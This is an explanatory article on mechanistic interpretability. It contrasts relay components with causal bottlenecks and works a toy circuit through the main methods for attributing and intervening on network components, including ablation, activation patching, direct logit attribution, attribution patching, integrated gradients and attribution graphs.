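# Relay nodes and causal bottlenecks in neural network circuits: telling components that carry information from those that drive behaviour

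## What it means to carry information and what it means to drive behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as one approach within interpretability, the wider effort to find out what models have learned and why they behave as they do. Researchers usually start from one narrow behaviour, such as a language model's choice between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject, and look for the internal parts responsible. A part can look responsible for two different reasons. It carries information if its output contains the information that the behaviour depends on, and it drives the behaviour if altering the part changes the behaviour. Parts often do one without the other.

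Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found mismatches in both directions between the information a component carries and its effect on the output, all within a single layer. They studied AION-1, a network that supports estimates of a galaxy's redshift (the stretching of its light, a proxy for distance) from brightness measurements and an image. Its first block contains twelve attention heads, units that move information around inside the network. The researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a property from a head's output alone, to each head to learn which held information about how spread out a galaxy looks. Head 1 scored highest, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) of 0.767, against 0.643 for the runner-up. But setting its output to zero changed the R² of the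 redshift estimates by less than 0.002, however extended the galaxies were. Probes recovered only weak information about dust from Head 3, yet zeroing it lowered the redshift R² by 0.052 overall and by 0.108 on the dustiest fifth of galaxies.

The network does use spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the R² fell from 0.931 to 0.556, well below the 0.869 that the brightness measurements give without an image. But the network doesn't need Head 1 to use spatial extent, because a probe on the other eleven heads recovers it about as well (0.771) as a probe on Head 1 does.

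### How components write to the residual stream

AION-1 is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, fragments of words, patches of an image) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then updates these vectors through a series of layers. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of it.

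Two kinds of component work on the stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, banks of simple units called neurons) process each token's vector separately. Both take a linear projection of the stream as input, compute something, and add the result back in without overwriting anything. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts this sum into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit makes its token more probable.

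Because each component adds its output to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and we can measure how much each component contributed to an output score, although a normalisation step rescales the stream before each read and complicates the calculation. Heads in the same layer run independently of each other. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this. A head's output is therefore available to everything downstream, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that any later component uses it. Later components may take the same information from somewhere else, or not use it at all.

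Elhage and colleagues also showed that the computation of a small attention-only transformer can be written as a sum over paths from input to output. A one-layer model has a direct path from the token vector to the output and one path through each head. Deeper models also have paths through several heads in succession, so the number of paths grows quickly with depth. A "route" is one of these paths, a chain of components from input to output in which each reads what an earlier one wrote. Most transformers have a great many routes between a given input and output, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting ablations.

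### Circuits

Only some of a network's components and routes should matter for any one behaviour, and that subset is called a circuit. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026), which analyses a transformer that classifies the debris of particle collisions, defines a circuit as the part of the computational graph that is causally responsible for a specified behaviour. The graph's nodes are components and its edges are the connections between them.

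Subject-verb agreement is a good example because we can say in advance what a circuit for it has to do. A model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) divide this task into three steps: registering the subject's number, moving that information to the position just before the verb, and favouring the matching verb form there. They found that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for these steps in Pythia-1b, a small language model with openly available training checkpoints.

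The researcher chooses what counts as a component, which can be a whole MLP layer, an attention head, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a recurring pattern that a second, separately trained model extracts from the activations). A circuit need not be the smallest set of components that can produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that much of the literature tests only whether the set is sufficient and does not claim that it is minimal. A component's membership in a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour would fail without it.

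### Dividing up credit, and changing the network

Researchers have two families of measurement for finding circuits, and they answer different questions.

Attribution methods take a completed run of the network on a prompt and divide the credit for its output among the components, without removing any of them. Direct logit attribution, for instance, scores each component by what it added directly to the final sum. Other methods multiply a component's activation (its value on that prompt) by a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the activation moved slightly. These gradient-based scores take little compute because one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every component.

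Intervention means changing a component and running the network again, so the result describes a different run, in which the component's output was different. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish factual explanations, such as a plot of where a head attended, from counterfactual ones, which concern what would happen without the head. Counterfactual explanations take more computation. For example, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, screened a mid-sized vision-language model by patching each of its 1,152 heads separately on each of 200 pairs of prompts.

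Because interventions take so much compute, researchers often use attribution scores to choose which components to intervene on. Yao and colleagues rank neurons by an attribution score, call the ranking a "hypothesis generator", and then intervene on the top candidates to test it. This seems the right way to treat attribution scores in general, because a score that credits a component with half of an output doesn't show what the network would have done without that component.

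In ablation, the simplest intervention, researchers replace a component's output with a stand-in and measure what changes. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over some dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods remove all the information the component's output carried about the particular prompt, including any unrelated to the behaviour under study.

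Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with one from a run on another prompt, chosen so that the two prompts differ only in the feature of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which are both in English, are both about a landmark, and should both be completed with a place name. If copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the prediction from Rome towards Paris, that activation had something to do with which landmark the prompt named. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the handling of language. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" are matched in the same way.

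### Necessary and sufficient

Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and its corrupted partner, which does not. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component's signal is sufficient to produce the behaviour there. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the signal is necessary for the behaviour. Ablation also tests necessity, but it replaces the activation with something less specific than the corrupted one.

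Zhang and colleagues tested each of AION-1's twelve blocks in both directions, restoring its clean contribution in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run. They used another galaxy's image as the corruption. With everything corrupted, the redshift estimates had an R² of −0.13, which is worse than always predicting the mean redshift. Restoring the first block alone brought the R² all the way back to 0.931, and corrupting it alone lowered the R² to −0.11. No other block passed both tests.

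Results are rarely so clean, and so it helps to have degrees. Yao and colleagues begin with an agreement gap G, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the right verb for the base prompt and the probability of the wrong one, averaged over many pairs. From this they define

necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

sufficiency = (G_base − G_patched) / (G_base − G_source)

G_ablated is the gap after mean ablation of the component. G_patched is the gap when the component is set to the value it had on the other prompt of the pair. G_source is the gap on that other prompt, still measured as the preference for the base prompt's verb, so it is negative if the model agrees correctly. Suppose the gap is 4 on "The key to the cabinet" and −4 on "The keys to the cabinet". An ablation that shrinks the gap to 1 gives a necessity of 0.75. A patch that shrinks the gap to 0, so that the model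 favours neither "is" nor "are", gives a sufficiency of 0.5. A sufficiency of 1 means that patching the component changed the gap as much as changing the subject itself.

Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If component C fires only when A and B both carry the signal, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary, but denoising just one doesn't restore it. If C instead fires when at least one of them carries the signal, denoising either is sufficient to restore the behaviour, but noising just one has no effect because the other still works. The second pattern is common in trained networks, which often contain backup components. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of it for an idealised network, which has families of two or more components where patching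 any single one flips the decision but ablating any single one doesn't.

Sufficiency is also hard to interpret for late components, because their clean activations already contain the results of everything upstream. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head that copies "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines the two words. Patching the neuron alone restores the answer, although the head and both words are also necessary. From this we learn something about the signal at that point in the network, but very little about where it came from.

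### Direct and total effects

Changing a component can alter the output directly, through the component's own contribution to the final sum, and indirectly, by changing what later components read and therefore what they write. The total effect includes both. To measure only the direct effect, researchers hold the outputs of later components at the values they had before the change. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

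A component's direct contribution to the final sum can differ greatly from its total effect, even in sign. The total effect can be large when the component writes nothing useful into the sum, if later components depend on its output. It can also be near zero for a component that writes a lot, if later components change their own output to compensate, which is called self-repair.

Other measurements fall in between, holding some later components fixed and leaving the rest free. Yao and colleagues use one to find out which attention head a neuron's signal travels through. They intervene on the neuron and record the effect, then repeat the intervention with what one head carries forward frozen at its original value. Whatever part of the effect disappears must have gone through that head. This kind of experiment, called path patching, can distinguish structures that look identical when we patch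 whole components. For example, it can distinguish a circuit where A affects the output only through B from one where A affects the output directly and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result.

### Relays and bottlenecks

A relay, in the strict sense, is a component that carries task information but whose removal alone leaves the behaviour intact, because another route exists. A bottleneck is a component through which every working route passes, so removing it alone removes the behaviour. Identifying a component as a relay requires evidence of the other route, since a component whose ablation changes nothing might not be a relay.

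Outside such definitions, "relay" has no settled meaning, so readers have to check what each author intends. Rai and Ganguly mean a head that works only when earlier heads are present. Zhang and colleagues mean a later head that passes on the effect of an earlier one. Gandikota and colleagues mean heads that fetch a result from one token and deliver it to another. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, instead contrasts "carriers", which hold most of the signal near the output, with an upstream "trigger" that activates them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a huge, redundant population of "evidence carrier" features and a much smaller number of "gate" features whose removal does far more damage. Those evidence carriers come nearest to relays in the strict sense, since no small subset of them is necessary. Most of the other usages describe what a component does with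 a signal, but not whether the network could work without that component.

A relay is also a bottleneck if the information has no alternative route. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped their sixteen relay heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked sixteen random heads from the same layers. The relay heads pass information along, and the behaviour depends on them as a group.

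So the difference between a relay and a bottleneck lies partly outside the component. Cutting the other route turns a relay into a bottleneck, even though the component keeps the same weights and writes the same vector into the stream. Examining the component in isolation, for example by looking at its attention pattern or testing how well a probe reads its output, would not reveal the change. Kadem and Zheng make a similar point about importance in general. They argue that if the effect of removing A depends on whether B is present, then importance emerges from the interaction and isn't a property of A.

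Routes can also move while the behaviour stays put. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that two heads controlled agreement early in training and a third, different head controlled it later, though the model was good at agreement throughout. A claim that some head is a bottleneck therefore holds for one checkpoint. It also holds only for the kind of prompt tested, and for one choice of unit. AION-1's first block is a bottleneck for the information that images add, while Head 1 inside that block is nothing of the kind. At the coarse extreme the claim becomes trivial: the whole residual stream at the final position is a bottleneck for every behaviour, since the output depends on nothing else. (The phrase "bottleneck activations" in Elhage and colleagues is about something different, the fact that the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons trying to communicate through it.)

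### A small example circuit

Real networks are too large for anyone to list all the routes, so it is useful to have a circuit small enough that the right answer is known beforehand. This one has a single input x, which is either 1 or 0, four components and an output y:

- S = x
- A = S
- R = S(1 − A)
- C = 2
- y = A + R + C

S registers the input. A copies S and writes the copy into the output. R is a backup that reads both S and A. The factor (1 − A) keeps R at zero while A carries the signal, so R is active only when the signal is present in S and missing from A. C writes 2 for every input. The output y represents a logit, and the sum A + R + C represents the residual stream at the end of the network. S is not a term in that sum, so it affects the output only through A and R.

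In normal operation the components take these values:

| Input x | S | A | R | C | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two inputs are a pair of matched prompts, and the behaviour is the 1-point difference between their values of y. Two routes lead from x to y, one through S and A and the other through S and R. S is the bottleneck because both routes pass through it. A is the relay, and C is a constant.

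## What an attribution score measures, and how a component can score high without mattering

With x = 1, three of the five main attribution methods give S a score of zero, even though every route through the example circuit passes through it. Each of these methods measures something narrower than everything the behaviour depends on, so a score is only useful if you know what the method measures.

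### Direct logit attribution

To compute direct logit attribution, a researcher takes the vector o that a component wrote at the last token and projects it onto the direction that separates the right token from a wrong one:

direct logit attribution = o · (u_right − u_wrong)

The two u vectors are the tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix. Before projecting, the researcher divides o by the same factor that the final normalisation divided the whole stream by. Each score is then in logits, and the scores of all the components add up to the right token's logit minus the wrong token's, apart from any bias terms.

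*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this score to find out why a model kept getting the letter A wrong. It projects every head's output onto the logit difference for the failing prompts. Three heads that the paper had already linked to the task push against the right answer, head 10.10 much more strongly than the other two. Projecting that head's output onto each capital letter shows that it pushes towards Q.

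The score measures only what a component wrote into the final sum. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a component at an earlier token has no direct effect, however much later components rely on it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) note in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* that the calculation skips all later computation, and so assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the stream until the end.

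In the example circuit with x = 1, the attribution scores are 2 for C, 1 for A, and 0 for both R and S. The constant has the highest score, and the bottleneck is tied for the lowest.

### Gradient × activation and attribution patching

The gradient at a component runs back from the output through every later component, so it covers indirect effects as well as direct ones. Multiplying it by the activation a gives

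gradient × activation = a · ∂y/∂a

This estimates how far y would fall if the activation shrank to zero and y kept changing at its initial rate. In other words, it is a straight-line guess at the result of zero ablation. Attribution patching makes the same kind of guess about activation patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives it in this form:

attribution patching = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

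Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is its corrupted partner, L is a metric such as the log-probability of the right answer, and the gradient is taken on the clean run. The score is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slope at one point. *MINAR* (2026) compares this to older work on explaining classifiers, where input × gradient approximates occlusion (blanking out part of the input to see what changes).

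The two formulas can go by the same name. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) defines edge attribution patching, the version that scores connections between components, as activation times gradient, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the difference between two prompts. A component that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero under the difference formula but can score very high under activation times gradient.

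Kramár and colleagues report that attribution patching scores every component on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, actually patching the neurons alone would take 2.7 billion forward passes on a 1,024-token prompt, one for each neuron at each token.

To see what the speed costs, we can write the example circuit's output in terms of S alone. Substituting A = S and R = S(1 − S) gives

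y = 2 + 2S − S²

and the gradient at S is 2 − 2S. At x = 1 this is 0, so gradient × activation and attribution patching both give S nothing. Yet setting S to 0 in that run lowers y from 3 to 2, an effect of 1. If we start from x = 0 instead and patch S up to 1, the gradient is 2 and attribution patching predicts a rise of 2, when the true rise is again 1. The same component on the same pair of prompts scores 0 or 2 depending on which prompt we call clean.

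The gradient is zero because, near S = 1, a small increase in S raises A and lowers R by equal amounts. It is accurate for small changes around that point, but it doesn't describe what happens as S goes all the way from 1 to 0.

A also gets a gradient of zero at x = 1, since any small loss in A brings an equal gain in R. This is correct for A, because removing it entirely raises R to 1 and leaves y at 3. So gradient scores are correct for the relay here but miss the bottleneck.

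### The corrections in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways attribution patching can miss an important component and designed a corrected version, AtP*, to deal with them.

Gradient-based attribution can underestimate the effect of changing an attention head's query or key, the vectors that determine where the head attends. The head turns its raw attention scores into weights between 0 and 1 using softmax, a function that is nearly flat when one token already has almost all the weight. A small change to the query or key then barely moves the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, but swapping in the query from another prompt may still shift the head's attention to other tokens. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra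 forward passes.

The other arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the linear approximation puts the indirect effect at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. A procedure called GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. In some of the passes, the two effects will no longer nearly cancel.

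In the example circuit, GradDrop would keep S from being missed, because blocking the gradient through R raises the gradient at S from 0 to 1. But it also raises the gradient at A from 0 to 1, so A gets credit for a contribution that R would have replaced.

Kramár and colleagues didn't measure how often AtP* gives an unimportant component a high score, because they expect researchers to actually patch the top-ranked components afterwards, which exposes any that do nothing. That is reasonable for a screening tool, but it means that AtP* offers no protection against false positives, the most serious error when someone claims to have found a bottleneck.

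### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

A flat spot at one end of the path does less harm if we sample the gradient along the whole path. Integrated gradients do this by averaging:

integrated gradients = (a(x) − a(x′)) · (average of ∂L/∂a on the way from x′ to x)

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the function by about 0.993, but its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient × input gives x a score near zero. Averaging the gradient over the path from 0 to 1 recovers 0.993, though the result still depends on the baseline and the path.

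The gradient for S, 2 − 2S, averages exactly 1 as S goes from 0 to 1, which matches the true effect. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a few steps, and the result depends on where in each step they take the gradient. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends the midpoint over the end, because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation. With five steps on the example circuit, the gradients average 0.8 when taken at the ends of the steps and 1 when taken at the midpoints.

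The choice of path causes a more serious problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the usual version for circuits, which moves the input embeddings from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and records the gradient at each component along the way. On the example circuit, this means moving x from 0 to 1. The gradient at A is 1 − S, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5 over the path, so A scores 0.5 even though ablating it at x = 1 has no effect. If we instead leave x at 1 and move only A's own activation, the gradient stays at 0 and A scores 0. The usual version therefore corrects the error in the bottleneck's score but introduces one in the relay's.

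The score of one half comes from averaging along the path. At x = 0 the circuit has no signal and R is off, so putting a 1 into A raises y by 1. At x = 1, removing the 1 from A leaves y unchanged. The average mixes A's sufficiency with its lack of necessity, and we can't tell from the score alone which we are looking at.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take another approach, which is to estimate the error of attribution patching and add it back. If δ is the change in the activation, then

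true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the output curves. Computing the second term costs one more backward pass. For S, H is −2. Patching upwards from x = 0, the linear estimate is 2 and the correction −1, giving 1. Patching downwards from x = 1, the estimate is 0 and the correction −1, again the true change. The correction is exact here only because y is quadratic in S. For larger changes in real networks, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and correct each one.

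They also use the ratio of the correction to the linear estimate as a warning sign. The estimate is probably sound if the ratio is well below 1, but the error may be as large as the estimate when the ratio is near 1. For S, the ratio is 0.5 starting from x = 0. They treat it as infinite starting from x = 1, because the estimate there is zero. A researcher can then score every component with little compute and correct only those with high ratios.

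Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network's response with that of the patched neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron alone left errors above 750%, worse than no correction. This matters for AtP* because recomputing one softmax exactly corrects only for the nonlinearity next to the patched component.

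The table gives each score at x = 1, with x = 0 as the other prompt. The last column shows how much y falls when we set only that component to its x = 0 value and let the rest of the circuit respond.

| Component | Direct logit attribution | Gradient × activation | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients (input path) | Actual fall in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
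| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Attribution graphs

The scores so far rate components one at a time. Attribution graphs also show how components feed each other, using smaller units than heads and MLP layers. These units come from transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active on any token. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what it reads from the stream, and a decoder vector d, which it writes to the stream.

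Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that the contribution of a source feature s to a later feature t at the same token has a simple form:

edge weight = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

The activation a_s varies with the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. Gradients through an ordinary MLP layer don't separate into a prompt-dependent part and a fixed part, because the layer's slope also changes with the prompt. When an attention head carries the signal between tokens, the formula also includes the head's attention weight and a matrix describing how the head transforms the signal.

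In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built whole-model graphs from such edges. Transcoders copy MLP layers imperfectly. In an 18-layer research model, replacing every MLP layer with the largest set of features preserved the top prediction on only half of a test set of prompts. So for each prompt, they built a "local replacement model" from the features and fixed error terms that correct the features' errors. It also holds the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. On that prompt, it reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature (before its activation threshold) is the sum of its incoming edges.

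To measure a feature's importance over all routes to the output, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the matrix of rescaled edges and I the identity matrix, the summed influence is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

M² covers routes of two steps, M³ covers routes of three, and so on. The strength of a route is the product of its edges. If a feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a second feature, and the second supplies 0.4 of the input to the answer's logit, the first feature has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by that route. If the first feature also has a direct edge of 0.1 to the logit, its total influence is 0.3. Researchers then prune the graph, keeping the nodes that account for most of the influence.

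Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the direct effects as exact, conditional on the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. The graph therefore leaves out any effect that removing a feature would have on where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues also note that matching the original model's output on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the replacement model would respond to a change as the original does.

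In the example circuit, R = S(1 − A) has the same form as an attention head, with S as the information it moves and (1 − A) as the weight. If we freeze the weight at 0, its value when x = 1, nothing flows through R. The output then receives 1 from A and 2 from C, which become ⅓ and ⅔ after rescaling. S has an influence of ⅓, all of it through A, so the relay and the bottleneck tie. The graph has no edge from A to R, so it doesn't show that A keeps the backup, R, switched off. Anyone reading the graph would expect the loss of A to lower y by 1.

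Ameisen and colleagues give cases where frozen attention left out the interesting part of the computation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows features for "Sally" at the earlier token promoting "Sally" at the end, but not why the heads attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model picked out the correct option.

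Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. A head's raw attention score is a product of what it reads at the attending token and what it reads at the attended one. If we write both as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

attention score = sum over pairs (i, j) of a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + bias and error terms

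Here v_i and v_j are the features' vectors, and W_QK is the matrix the head uses to compare the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to each edge, so that a researcher knows which heads to explain. In the Aunt Sally text, the heads that carried "Sally" forward matched features at the second "Aunt" with features at "Sally" that represent a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from those heads' attention calculation, and from nothing else, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

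The number of possible chains of heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with features of the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one head. Edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may be accurate only very close to the prompt being studied. The method also decomposes raw attention scores, but a head's final attention depends on how the tokens' scores compare, and researchers still have to look for the lower-scoring tokens by hand.

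Even a complete attribution graph would describe only a single prompt. A joint review by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares these graphs to "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds in general.

### High scores without a matching effect

A component can score high even when the behaviour survives its removal. C is the simplest example. Direct logit attribution and gradient × activation both give it a score of 2, which matches its effect on y, since zeroing C would lower y by 2. But C adds the same 2 on both prompts, so removing it doesn't change the difference in y between them. Attribution patching gives C a score of 0. Integrated gradients also give 0 if the baseline is the matched prompt, but 2 if the baseline is zero activation.

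Attribution graphs have the same weakness as direct logit attribution. Hanna and Ameisen studied how the Qwen-3 family of models chooses between "a" and "an" before writing the noun that follows. Features for the upcoming noun carried only a small share of the influence in their graphs, although the noun decides the article. They think much of the rest went through features that raise both "a" and "an".

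A component's contribution may also be cancelled by another component during an ordinary run. Janiak and colleagues found this in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They measured how much of one first-layer head's output remained at each stage of the residual stream. Nearly all of it survived until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and the remaining share dropped to 0.12. When they removed the early head's output from what those heads copy, the share stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to that output.

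Direct logit attribution credits the early head with a vector that later heads mostly erase. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head's score favours "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues then fed the head 300 unrelated texts, and its score hardly changed. The same test strongly changed the scores of the heads that had scored highest on the original prompts, as it should. The early head's contribution is therefore both nearly constant and short-lived. The researchers recommend testing on prompts with different correct answers, where spurious scores tend to average out.

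Gradient scores largely avoid this mistake, because the gradient includes the erasing heads' response. But many pipelines reintroduce it by taking absolute values. *Beyond Patching* describes per-component scores that add up the absolute scores of all the connections at a component, so connections of +3 and −3 give a score of 6. Summed influence in an attribution graph also uses absolute edge weights. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each pair of prompts before averaging, so a component that helps on half the pairs and hurts equally on the other half gets a high score even though its average effect is zero. They do this to avoid overlooking components, which is sensible, but it means the score can't be read as an average effect.

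Compensation differs from erasure in that the later component changes only after the removal. Direct logit attribution can't register it at all, and gives A the full 1 that it wrote. Whether gradients register it depends on how the backup switches on. R in the example circuit responds smoothly, so the gradient at A is correctly 0. Suppose we replace R with a backup that has a threshold:

R = max(0, S − 2A)

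With x = 1, S − 2A is −1 and R is 0, and a small reduction in A leaves R at 0. The gradient at A is therefore 1, and both gradient × activation and attribution patching predict that removing A will lower y by 1. But removing A raises R to 1, so y doesn't change. Integrated gradients along the input path also give A a score of 1, because S and A rise together and R stays at 0. Only integrated gradients along A's own activation, with x held at 1, give A a score of 0, because that path passes through the region where R is active.

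An attribution graph contains only features that are active on the prompt, so it would also miss this backup. Ameisen and colleagues list inactive features among the method's limitations and suggest searching for those "one ablation away" from being active. Attention heads can also act as backups. Kamath and colleagues needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads when they kept the other heads' attention patterns from changing.

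When two components carry the same signal, removing one may have no effect even if no other component changes its behaviour. Suppose B₁ = B₂ = S, and a later component computes min(1, B₁ + B₂), so it needs only one of them. When both are 1, their sum is 2 and the response is flat, so the gradient for each copy is zero. This correctly gives the effect of removing either copy alone, but removing both would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients along the input path give each copy ½, because the response rises over the first half of the path and is flat over the second. The first layer of an attribution graph also gives each copy ½, because each supplies half of the later component's input. These scores divide credit fairly between the copies but overstate the effect of removing either one.

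If two heads carrying the same information both write directly into the final sum, whether either one matters depends on how we measure the behaviour. Suppose each adds 3 to a logit difference of 6. Direct logit attribution correctly predicts that removing either head lowers the difference by 3, if nothing else responds. But the model's top answer stays the same, so a researcher who counts correct answers will find no effect.

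Curvature can make scores too high, although it is usually cited as a reason they are too low. Attribution patching from x = 0 gives S twice its true effect. The error is worse for the effect of S on R in the original circuit. Since R = S(1 − S) has slope 1 at S = 0, attribution patching predicts that moving S to 1 will raise R by 1, but R is 0 at both values of S. Integrated gradients and Zhang and Wang's correction both give the correct effect here. Direct logit attribution doesn't use a slope to estimate what a component wrote, so this error can't affect it.

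The remaining problem is that a gradient measures the change in output per unit of activation, and a unit doesn't mean the same thing at every depth. Ameisen and colleagues observe that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially through the layers of many models. Because the stream is normalised before each read, a write of a given size should have more effect in early layers, where the norm is still small. Ranking components by gradient size alone would then favour early ones even if they wrote very little. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, or by its difference between prompts, removes this bias. If we made an activation ten times larger and the weights that read it ten times smaller, the gradient would shrink tenfold and the product would stay the same. Direct logit attribution also avoids the problem, because it divides every component's output by the same final normalisation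 factor.

Any noise in the gradient still affects the product, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that gradients in deep networks can fluctuate wildly between nearby inputs. Attribution graphs handle the units by rescaling each node's inputs to sum to 1, but they hold the model's normalisation denominators fixed. Removing a large write would shrink the residual stream, so normalisation would amplify everything left in it, and the graph can't represent that change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why their replacement model predicts the size of a perturbation's effects less accurately than their direction.

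## How attribution rankings compare with interventions

Researchers can check an attribution ranking by intervening on the same components, ranking them by the size of the effect, and comparing the two rankings. Every component needs its own run, so most checks cover a sample of components or a handful of prompts. Researchers usually measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

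### Scores that track ablations

Some of the closest agreement comes from UNPACK, a method that Chen, Plaat and van Stein introduced in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026). It needs one forward pass and no gradients. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any later head or MLP layer splits into one part for each component that wrote to the stream. If a component wrote the vector c, its scores are

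effect on a head = standard deviation, across tokens, of what c adds to the head's raw attention scores

effect on an MLP layer = length of the vector c · W_up

W_up is the matrix that turns the stream into the inputs of the layer's neurons. The score for heads uses the spread across tokens because adding the same amount to every raw attention score doesn't change the final attention weights. The component's total on each channel is the sum of its scores over all later heads or all later MLP layers.

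Chen and colleagues then subtracted each component's vector from the input of every later attention layer, or of every later MLP layer, and measured the rise in perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) on 200 sentences. They tested five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for the attention channel and 0.86 to 0.96 for the MLP channel, depending on the model.

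These high numbers come from a fairly easy test. It covered 56 to 156 components per model, about five from each layer, which the researchers chose to span the range of scores. Components with very different scores are easier to rank than components with similar ones. The score and the ablation also concern the same vector and the same readers, so a component that writes a long vector will tend to score high and to do damage when ablated. Comparing the score with the length of each vector would show how much the rest of the formula adds. The test also measured perplexity on general text rather than a specific behaviour. A component can matter for predicting all kinds of text without having a particular role in the task under study.

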